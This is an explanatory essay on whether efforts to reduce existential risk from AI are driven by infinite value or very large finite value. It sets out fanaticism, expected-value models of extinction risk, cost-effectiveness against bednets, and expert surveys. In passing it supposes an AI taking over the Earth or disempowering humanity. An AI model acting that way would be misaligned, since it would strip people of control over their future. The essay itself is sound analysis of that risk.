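# Reducing Existential Risk from AI: Is the Motive Infinite Value or Very Large Finite Value?

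## What are the two motives, and where did the question arise?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic with no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would an AI takeover that left some people alive but permanently without a say over the future. Many people now spend their careers or their money on making an AI catastrophe of this kind less likely, and their reasons differ.

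Some people who work to reduce existential risk from AI may be thinking of infinite value, which means value larger than any finite amount, such as an unending series of good lives. People can work towards this only if humanity survives, so protecting humanity plausibly makes it more likely. Someone who chooses an action for that reason acts on the infinite motive. Others may be thinking of a future that ends, but only after so many lives that slightly raising the odds of reaching it outweighs nearly everything else a person could do. They act on the large-finite motive. Both amounts are too large to picture, but they differ when multiplied by a probability. A large finite value becomes small if the probability is small enough, while an infinite value stays infinite at any probability above zero.

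### Expected value and fanaticism

Both motives are usually associated with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. A longtermist might pay more today for a nuclear waste store that stays sealed for ten thousand years instead of three hundred, although nobody now alive would notice the difference. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it in *The case for strong longtermism* and take the far future to begin about a century from now.

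Their main argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kowalczyk gives an example in *Saving Fanaticism*. A rescue captain can either go to an island with one person on it, with certainty of reaching it, or try for an island with four people, with a one-in-three chance of reaching it. The second option has an expected value of four-thirds of a life saved, so it is better by this measure, even though there is a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

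Few people would find that captain unhinged. But the same calculation applies to far smaller probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a one followed by eighteen zeros). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

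Such gambles rest on fanaticism, the view that any certain, modest good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain. The name sounds like an insult, but some philosophers accept the view because they think every way of denying it has worse consequences.

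Every quantity in that definition is finite, but Wilkinson's leading example involves an infinite one. In Dyson's Wager, which borrows an idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be abundant in the distant future, and there is a minute chance that the donation would make infinitely many blissful lives possible. On a theory of value that adds up the good in every life, the research has the greater expected value even if that chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, and even if the bednets would save a billion people.

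The word "fanaticism" covers two ideas, which Kowalczyk carefully distinguishes. The "fanaticism problem" in Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* was the worry that any chance of an infinite good would outweigh any finite good. The usage that later became standard concerns finite goods that grow without limit. A person could accept the finite principle while thinking that infinite value is impossible. The argument below started with a further question, whether someone who accepts the finite principle and doesn't rule out infinite value must pursue it.

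### The exchange between Shah and Malde

On 29 April 2022 the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, posted a plain-language digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. *Paper summary* (Thornley 2022), as the digest is titled, includes Greaves and MacAskill's two replies to the charge of fanaticism. One is that the probabilities at issue may not be so small. The other is that denying fanaticism has implausible consequences, so perhaps people should be fanatical on balance.

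Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, responded to the second reply the next day. Shah asked whether people who accept fanaticism shouldn't pursue the highest probability of infinite utility (meaning infinite value). Longtermists did not seem to reason that way, although Shah granted from the start that doing so would probably lead to similar actions, since people have to survive to affect anything.

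Another reader asked what infinite utility could be, and Shah offered three possibilities. People might learn to put off the heat death of the universe indefinitely. They might find an arrangement of matter whose experiences are so pleasant that creating it for one second would be worth any finite amount of torture. Or they might discover new physics that permits computers able to run infinitely many simulations of happy people. Shah conceded that the first is not strictly infinite, because something could always destroy everything of value, but thought that making that risk low enough would allow utility to grow without limit, leading to the same fanatical conclusion. Shah didn't consider any of the three likely, but the argument only required them to be possible and open to some influence.

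The reply came from Jack Malde, a non-academic who had written on the Forum about strong longtermism before. Malde was not convinced that longtermists avoid fanatical reasoning, and pointed to Bostrom's argument that delay and extinction would waste an astronomical number of possible lives. That argument rests on extremely high utility, and Malde noted that Bostrom expressly sets aside the possibility of infinitely many people. On 2 May, unsure whether the two of them disagreed at all, Shah laid the position out as four claims, which run in substance as follows:

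- (a) Accepting fanaticism implies choosing the actions that most increase the probability of infinite utility.
- (b) Longtermists do not currently choose their actions by how much they increase that probability.
- (c) Therefore longtermists do not currently accept fanaticism, though they might in the future.
- (d) Since they do not accept it, they should not use "fanaticism is fine" as an argument to persuade people of longtermism.

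Claim (d) is the practical part of the argument. It objects to advocates winning converts with a principle they do not live by. This objection applies to only one of the two replies in Thornley's digest, because an advocate who thinks the probabilities are not that small does not need fanaticism.

Malde rejected (b) but accepted that longtermists are choosing the actions that most increase the probability of infinite utility, because they are reducing existential risk. Malde doubted that infinite utility is their motivation, which might just be "incredibly high utility". Malde expected the difference to show only later, if humanity ever became safe enough to think at leisure about what to do with its future, a period that longtermists call the long reflection. It would then be easier to tell the fanatics from the rest.

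Shah answered that this was no objection, because (b) was about the "motivation or reasoning" by which people choose. Malde called that fair but remained unsure about the motivation. Shah was more confident that most longtermists do not have infinite utility in mind. Neither cited a survey, a grant decision or anyone's stated reasons, so at this stage both were relying on their impressions of a community they knew.

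They continued the discussion for two more days, mostly about whether it is fanatical to act when one person's effect on the outcome is tiny. By 4 May they had agreed that there is something weird about spending a career looking for ways to create infinitely large baby universes, and Malde ended by saying that he doubted they had disagreed much.

### An older version of the argument

The core of Shah's case is the step from (a) and (b) to (c). If people held this view, they would act in a certain way. They do not act that way, so they do not hold it. The same argument appeared on an internet mailing list in December 1998. *Infinite utility* (Bostrom 1998) had raised a puzzle about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth staking one's life on. If future benefits count in full however distant they are, every human action has infinite expected utility, because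 any action has some chance of leading to eternal bliss. It might then seem reasonable to pick the action most likely to lead there. Bostrom would certainly prefer a 50% chance of heaven to a 1% chance, although both have the same infinite expected value.

The economist Hanson (1998) reversed this argument within hours. He argued that the vast majority of people don't choose actions solely by how they affect the chance of eternal bliss, so they must be discounting future benefits. Bostrom (1998) agreed, said that the real worry was about utilitarian ethics, and sketched a two-step rule that puts infinite outcomes first.

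Hanson and Shah both observe that people do not act as though only infinite value mattered, but they draw different conclusions. Hanson concluded that people discount the future, while Shah concluded that longtermists, who mostly pride themselves on not discounting the welfare of future people, reject fanaticism. An argument of this form can show that some premise must be rejected, but not, by itself, which one. People may also fail to act on a view because they have not worked out what it implies.

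### What an action does, what justifies it and why someone chose it

Shah and Malde misunderstood each other for a while because they were discussing three questions about existential risk work at once: what the work brings about, what would justify doing it, and why the person doing it chose it.

Malde's remark that longtermists are "choosing the actions that most increase" the probability of infinite utility can be read as an answer to the first question or the third. An orchestra that hires the best violinist at an audition may also be hiring the tallest applicant, without having chosen anyone for height. Likewise, a longtermist may choose the action that most increases the chance of infinite value without ever having thought about infinite value.

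Philosophers of action have standard terms for the other two questions. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would be just as justified and the children would benefit equally, but the minister's motive would be different.

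Justification and motive can differ even without corruption, because a justification may be too abstruse for anyone to act on. Bostrom considers a theory on which genocide is ultimately wrong because it lowers the chance of an infinitely good world relative to the chance of an infinitely bad one. He admits that this may seem too brittle to be the real reason, but a defender of the theory could reply that most people have never heard of any systematic ethical theory and still act decently. They refrain from genocide because it greatly harms large numbers of people. If the theory were true, infinite value would ultimately justify their conduct without being part of their motive.

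Shah's claim (a) is about justification, meaning what a person who accepts a certain principle is committed to doing. Claim (b) is about motive. Malde's point that reducing existential risk raises the probability of infinite utility is about effect, so it can be correct even if (b) is true.

### One cheque, three motives

Suppose a donor writes a cheque for $10,000 to a group that does research on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If effects are proportional to money, the donor's share is a chance of one in ten billion. (They give that same figure for a $10,000 donor but derive it from a budget of $10 billion, which would make it one in a hundred billion.)

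A donor with the large-finite motive compares the expected number of lives each option would save. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. One ten-billionth of that is 10<sup>14</sup>, so the cheque is worth a hundred trillion lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets, at about $4,000 for each life saved, would save two or three people, so the donor signs the cheque.

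With the infinite motive, the donor has no such product to calculate. This donor might believe that a humanity that survives has a one-in-a-million chance of achieving infinite value. The cheque then raises the probability of infinite value by one part in 10<sup>16</sup>. No number of bednets is worth more than that unless bednets also affect the probability, so the only serious alternatives are other ways of raising it. If the donor can't think of a better one, they send the same cheque to the same group.

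Shah briefly raised a third candidate, the ordinary-stakes motive, which is concern for people now alive and the next few generations. He said that trying to reduce the chance of everyone dying, when there is a specific and not especially unlikely way for it to happen, is right according to "all sorts of belief systems, not just longtermism". The comparison with bednets is closer on this motive, because one ten-billionth of eight billion people is 0.8 of a life, which is fewer than the bednets would save. But Greaves and MacAskill offered their figure as a lower bound, and a donor who thinks that good safety research does ten times better would expect to save eight people now living, which is reason enough to give without considering the distant future.

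Nanda (2022) described this motive while working full-time on AI safety. *Post 45*, published less than three months before the Forum exchange, argues that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within his lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem, without any moral philosophy about future generations. Nanda was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, gave people now alive significantly more weight than people in the distant future, and did "not really identify as a longtermist". As far as he could see, these disagreements had basically no important implications for what he did.

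## How does the argument from a very large finite future work?

The large-finite motive rests on multiplying the number of lives the future would hold if no catastrophe cut it short by the amount an action raises the probability of that future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, use deliberately cautious figures. They assume that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is at least 0.001 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion. They also assume that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That reduction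 of one in two million, multiplied by 100 trillion, gives 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each.

The number of lives saved is proportional to each input in the estimate. If the expected future held half as many people, or if the system worked half as well, the system would save 25 million lives.

### Estimating the size of the future

As Greaves and MacAskill note, Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies maximising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 he showed that the argument doesn't depend on settling space. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there are 10<sup>16</sup> lives to come. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth a hundred million lives.

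Greaves and MacAskill reach their much larger figure of 10<sup>24</sup> by including futures with space settlement and digital minds. If humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, they expect 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. A civilisation that spread through the solar system would have 10<sup>27</sup>, one that filled the Milky Way would have 10<sup>36</sup>, and if conscious digital minds are possible, the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>45</sup>. These numbers differ so much that the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest future a person takes at all seriously. A one-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives on its own, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people would only halve the total.

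Greaves and MacAskill regard 10<sup>24</sup> lives as a low figure. They also have some sympathy with the objection that using it would make the whole case depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, and they repeat each calculation with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> lives.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill's best-measured example is the search for dangerous asteroids. Finding nearly all the remaining ones more than ten kilometres across would cost at most another $1.2 billion. The chance that one of these hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by a twentieth. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of one in 300 billion. On the main estimate, that is worth about three trillion lives, or roughly 300,000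 for each $100.

For pandemics, they consider spending $250 billion on health systems to cut a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction by a hundredth. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying these percentages gives the one-in-100,000 reduction used for the donor's cheque. Each $100 therefore reduces the risk by one in a trillion, which, with 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, saves a trillion lives in expectation.

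| Expected lives saved per $100 | If the future holds 10<sup>24</sup> | If it holds 10<sup>18</sup> | If it holds 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do worse than bednets, and only AI work still does better. But the AI estimate has the weakest evidence, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. Their 0.1% figure is cautious, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, but the claim that $1 billion would avert one catastrophe in a hundred is their own judgement.

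Even for asteroids, estimates of the inputs differ widely. Greaves and colleagues put the risk of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, while the assumptions behind the table put the remaining risk at one in 15 billion. Both papers date from 2021 and share two authors. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, asteroid work costs $400 per life on the first set of figures and more than $3 million on the second, which makes it either ten times more cost-effective than bednets or hundreds of times less.

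If $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe, the expected number of future lives must be at least 25 billion for it to save as many lives as $100 spent on bednets. That is far below 10<sup>24</sup>, but some projections barely exceed it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports a projection by the economists Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At 30 billion, the $100 saves 0.03 lives, about the same as bednets. A longtermist can reply that no one should be certain of a fertility rate for all future centuries. Even a 1% chance of 10<sup>14</sup> lives makes the expected number a trillion, forty times the break-even point.

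### When the danger returns every century

The multiplication assumes that humanity wins or loses the whole future at once, although surviving this century only gets humanity to the next one, which will have its own dangers. In Bostrom's 2013 example, humanity must survive ten million centuries for all 10<sup>16</sup> lives to be lived. Even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of that requires keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15–20%. Thorstad therefore argues that Bostrom's reduction only sounds small, because most of it would have to come from future generations, which nobody alive today controls.

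Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) turns this into a model, building on work by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

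If existential risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The probability of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, *v*, plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* from later centuries, for a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

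The risk cancels out because halving a 20% risk adds ten times as much to the probability of survival as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is worth only a tenth as much. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain at most *v*, the value of one century. So a person who thinks extinction is very likely, and expects it to stay likely, has no more reason to reduce the risk than an optimist who can remove the same fraction of a smaller risk. If both can remove the same number of percentage points instead, the pessimist has less reason.

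The AI calculation gives very different results in this model. Assuming ten billion lives per century and the same one-in-100,000 reduction for $1 billion, $100 saves 0.05 lives if the total risk is 20% in every century. That is only twice as many as bednets save. At a risk of 1% per century, $100 saves one life, and at 0.1% it saves ten. The trillion lives in the table would require a future much longer or much more crowded than any of these.

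Thorstad also considers futures that improve. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century and 500*v* when it is 0.02%. If value grows with the square of that number, the gains are 4.5*v* and five million *v*. Growth greatly strengthens the argument, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

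### If the danger passes

Many longtermists do not expect the risk to stay constant. They think humanity is going through a "time of perils", in which new technology has made extinction unusually likely, and that the risk will fall sharply for anyone who gets through it. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>.

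The first part covers the dangerous period and can't exceed *v*. In the second part, *fr* is the added chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and *V*<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the safer future after them.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160*v*. But if the 20% risk lasts for fifty centuries, the cut is worth only 0.1*v* at either level of later risk, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and then a long life ahead. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but someone who faces the same odds every day for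 a year would do better to enjoy the time that is left.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the danger will end soon. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect that it will and finds them inconclusive. Humanity might become wiser, but neither Ord nor the astronomer Carl Sagan, who both hope for this, has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by a large factor. Richer societies might spend more on safety. They do in Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, but it treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas engineered diseases and AI come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk, and a few colonists on Mars probably couldn't hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth.

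Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. He considers the question too large for one paper. This is a serious gap for AI safety work, since people may work on AI partly because they believe it will make everything afterwards much safer if it goes well.

Even inconclusive reasons to expect a safe future may be enough for the large-finite motive, because it averages over possibilities. Suppose someone has only 1% credence that the danger will last two centuries and that the risk will then fall to one in a million per century. If that view is right, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000*v*. At 1% credence, this possibility still adds 160*v* to the expected value, whereas the cut is worth only 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20% for ever. To bring the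 average down, Thorstad would have to show that a safe future is extremely unlikely, not just raise doubts about the arguments for it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It also questions the constant risk of 0.1% per year that the economist Nicholas Stern used, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds Stern's rate and a tenth of that rate equally credible has to average the chances of survival rather than the rates. Humanity has about a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years at Stern's rate and a 37% chance at the lower one. The average is about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate, and the lower rate's share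 grows over longer periods.

### Finite futures with infinite expected value

A person could go further and give some credence to every rate, however low. The total would then be finite or infinite, depending on how they spread their credence across the rates.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán takes the model that Ord and Thorstad used and extends it to twenty combinations of risk and growth. In all of them, the value of reducing risk converges, meaning it approaches a finite total however long the universe lasts. This happens whenever the risk per year settles at a fixed level above zero and the value of each year grows no faster than a power of elapsed time. The probability of survival then shrinks by a fixed proportion every year, which eventually outweighs the growth. If the risk fell towards zero quickly enough, humanity would have some chance of never dying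 out, and the total could be infinite.

A fixed level of risk is a strong assumption, though. At one in 10,000 per year, Muñoz Morán's default for the safe period, the chance of lasting another million years is about one in 10<sup>43</sup>. Hardly anyone knows enough about the distant future to be that sure. Someone who is unsure of the level can get an infinite answer even if they are certain it is above zero.

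The St Petersburg game, an old gambling puzzle, illustrates the reason. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected value. There is no last prize, so the expected value is infinite, even though every player wins a finite sum.

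Long-run extinction risk can work in the same way. Suppose that after the present dangers humanity will face a constant risk per century, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%. The risk has a one-in-two chance of being between 0.5% and 1%, which gives an expected future of 100 to 200 centuries, and a one-in-four chance of being between 0.25% and 0.5%, which gives 200 to 400 centuries. Each further halving of the risk is half as likely and doubles the expected length, so each adds at least 50 centuries to the average. Because there is no limit to the number of halvings, the expected length of the future is infinite. Yet every future that could happen is finite, because humanity is certain to die out eventually at any risk above zero, and the probability that the risk is exactly zero is nil.

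Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive the present dangers then has infinite expected value. (This depends on the present danger being separate from the long-run one. If a single unknown rate applied to every century, including this one, Thorstad's result would hold at each possible rate, and the gain would still be only *fv*.)

### When the expected value is undefined

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may be harder to evaluate still, because it could also turn out to be terrible. The Pasadena game shows what can go wrong. It uses the same coin as the St Petersburg game, but the outcomes alternate between good and bad: +2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, +8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

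The series sums to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 1.04 if one takes two positive terms for every negative one. The terms can be reordered to give any total. The definition of expected value doesn't specify which order to use, so the game has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes even a small chance of playing it.

Wilkinson puts little weight on the argument that nobody can rule out a future Pasadena game, since people may reasonably claim to know that it won't happen. The main argument uses a model of life after the point where present evidence about the future runs out. In this model, civilisation spreads into separate clusters, and as the universe expands they move too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. Total value is the clusters' combined lifespan in years multiplied by the average value of a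 year, which could be negative.

The probability of enormous totals, good or bad, falls off slowly in this model. To simplify it, Wilkinson substitutes a distribution called the Aquila game, in which the chance of a total near *v* shrinks roughly in proportion to |*v*|<sup>−3/2</sup>. That is too slow for an expected value to exist, even though the total is certain to be finite. (The certainty is fragile. In standard models of populations that grow in this way, a population has some chance of never dying out as soon as its members reproduce faster than they die.)

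Wilkinson grants that such growth may be physically impossible, or that one event might destroy every cluster at once. But if a person gives the model any credence at all, their overall prospect has no expected value either. This makes expected value useless for every choice. It can't be used to rank saving a child above doing nothing, or to show that two breakfast cereals are equally good when they affect the future in exactly the same way.

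Wilkinson's repair, Invariant Value Theory, keeps ordinary expected values wherever they exist. Where they don't, it orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, leaves out an equal, small amount of probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. If the result approaches a fixed number as the amount left out shrinks towards zero, that number is the option's value. When good and bad futures are equally likely, the two ends cancel out and the Aquila game is worth zero. An extended version compares two options outcome by outcome in the same way, so it can also rank actions that change the probability of survival.

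The repair violates a principle called Independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never change which of the two is better. Wilkinson considers this tolerable because any theory that keeps Independence here must give up something else that is very plausible. An alternative is to give less and less weight to each further increase in value, so that enormous outcomes no longer dominate the sum, but that means giving up neutrality about risk.

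The repaired theory also implies that if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability of reaching it, however slight, is better than any guaranteed finite benefit. Wilkinson describes such changes as, in effect, infinitely more valuable than improving any finite number of present lives. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has the same implication, but he allows that his theory might also fail under a more complicated model of the future.

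### Where the two motives run together

In the earlier calculations, a smaller future or a weaker intervention could tip the balance back to bednets. In Wilkinson's model, and in the example with an unknown long-run risk, this no longer happens. Someone who is sure that no outcome has infinite value would still prefer the smallest increase in humanity's chances to saving any number of people now, provided the increase is real. That is just how someone with the infinite motive would choose. (Whether a person should accept such tiny probabilities is a separate dispute.)

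Advocates sometimes switch from one motive to the other without saying so. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* first argues that advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so even a doomed humanity would have a great deal to lose. It then adds that there is a nonzero chance of infinite value, which, assuming fanaticism, will outweigh everything else. If that is right, the size of the finite future doesn't matter to the argument.

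The two motives still differ in what each person hopes for. When the long-run risk is unknown but certainly above zero, the probability of an infinite outcome is zero whatever anyone does, and only the average over finite futures is infinite. The difference would matter if physicists proved that the reachable universe can support only a limited number of lives for a limited time. A donor motivated by infinite value would then have nothing to pursue, while a donor motivated by very large finite value would need to recalculate the value of reducing the risk and compare it with the good the same money could do elsewhere, such as by buying bednets.

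## Is a very large future needed to justify work on AI risk?

If lives more than a few generations away counted for nothing, only the ordinary-stakes motive would remain. Some people who work on AI risk think that motive is enough to justify the work.

Nanda's essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*. Besides the 1% threshold for AI, it proposes a threshold for pandemics of a 0.1% chance of extinction within his lifetime. Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He left out moral philosophy partly for tactical reasons. He argued that newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas at once, and that most people who come to believe AI may soon kill everyone will want to act, whatever they think of future generations, while people who are persuaded about future generations but think AI is harmless will not.

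Alexander (2022) argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that AI whose goals conflict with ours might kill "you and everyone you know", and that nobody has to care about the year 30,000 to object to that. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the best global health charities. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million for so small a chance.

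### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Their answers depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. If it remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 5% and 10%. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even the 1% estimate implies at least eight million expected deaths by 2050.

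That question covered outcomes much less severe than extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that did ask about extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in an *FAQ* defending its methods that the question had four versions. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

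Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed this question. It also cites critics who think speculation about extinction distracts people from present harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The four versions of the question produced similar answers, so the result is less likely to come from one unlucky choice of words, but the researchers could still all be wrong. A 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is also not a 5% chance that everyone dies, because disempowerment need not kill anyone.

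Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* seems to suggest the opposite. Only 3% of the researchers it covers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and this threat was not among their top ten concerns. But a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

### The sum for people now alive

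A high risk doesn't by itself justify spending money, because the money might not reduce it. A donor needs to know how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

Suppose work on AI risk cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of the experts' 1% estimate for 2050 or a fiftieth of their 5% estimate. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so saving that many lives with bednets would cost $32 billion. AI work is better value than bednets if it can achieve this cut for less.

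Nobody knows what the cut would cost. In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader supposed $100 billion and another estimated less than $10 billion. At $10 billion, each life costs $1,250, less than a third of what it costs with bednets. At $100 billion, it costs $12,500, about three times as much as with bednets. (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for AI also works out at $100 billion.)

The reader who supposed $100 billion arrived at a lower cost, about $1,800 per life, by counting the next seven generations. But if everyone died, those generations would never be born, so counting them as lives saved assumes that it is good for more people to exist. Nanda wanted to avoid that kind of philosophical claim. The cost per life also rises if the catastrophe would kill fewer people. If it would kill only a tenth of the population, the same cut in risk saves 800,000 lives, which is $12,500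 per life even at a total cost of $10 billion.

So AI work can beat bednets even without counting the distant future, but new evidence could easily reverse that. Another commenter put the advantage at only one or two orders of magnitude. For someone who counts 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the advantage is too large to be reversed so easily.

The comparison is also about donations, but people can give their labour instead. Nanda argues that it is very hard to turn billions of dollars into useful safety research. Someone who can do the research might therefore achieve more by doing it than by taking a well-paid job and buying bednets, even if donating to safety work would be poor value.

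### What a government should pay

Bednets are an unusually demanding benchmark, because the US government will pay more than a thousand times as much to save an American life as it costs to save a life with bednets. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for things like road safety and apply it to nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

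The test starts from what people will pay to make themselves slightly safer. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that started at $7 million.

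Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

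They then propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that these would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- The cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
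- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

Even this last figure exceeds the cost, and it leaves out foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their case. They think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

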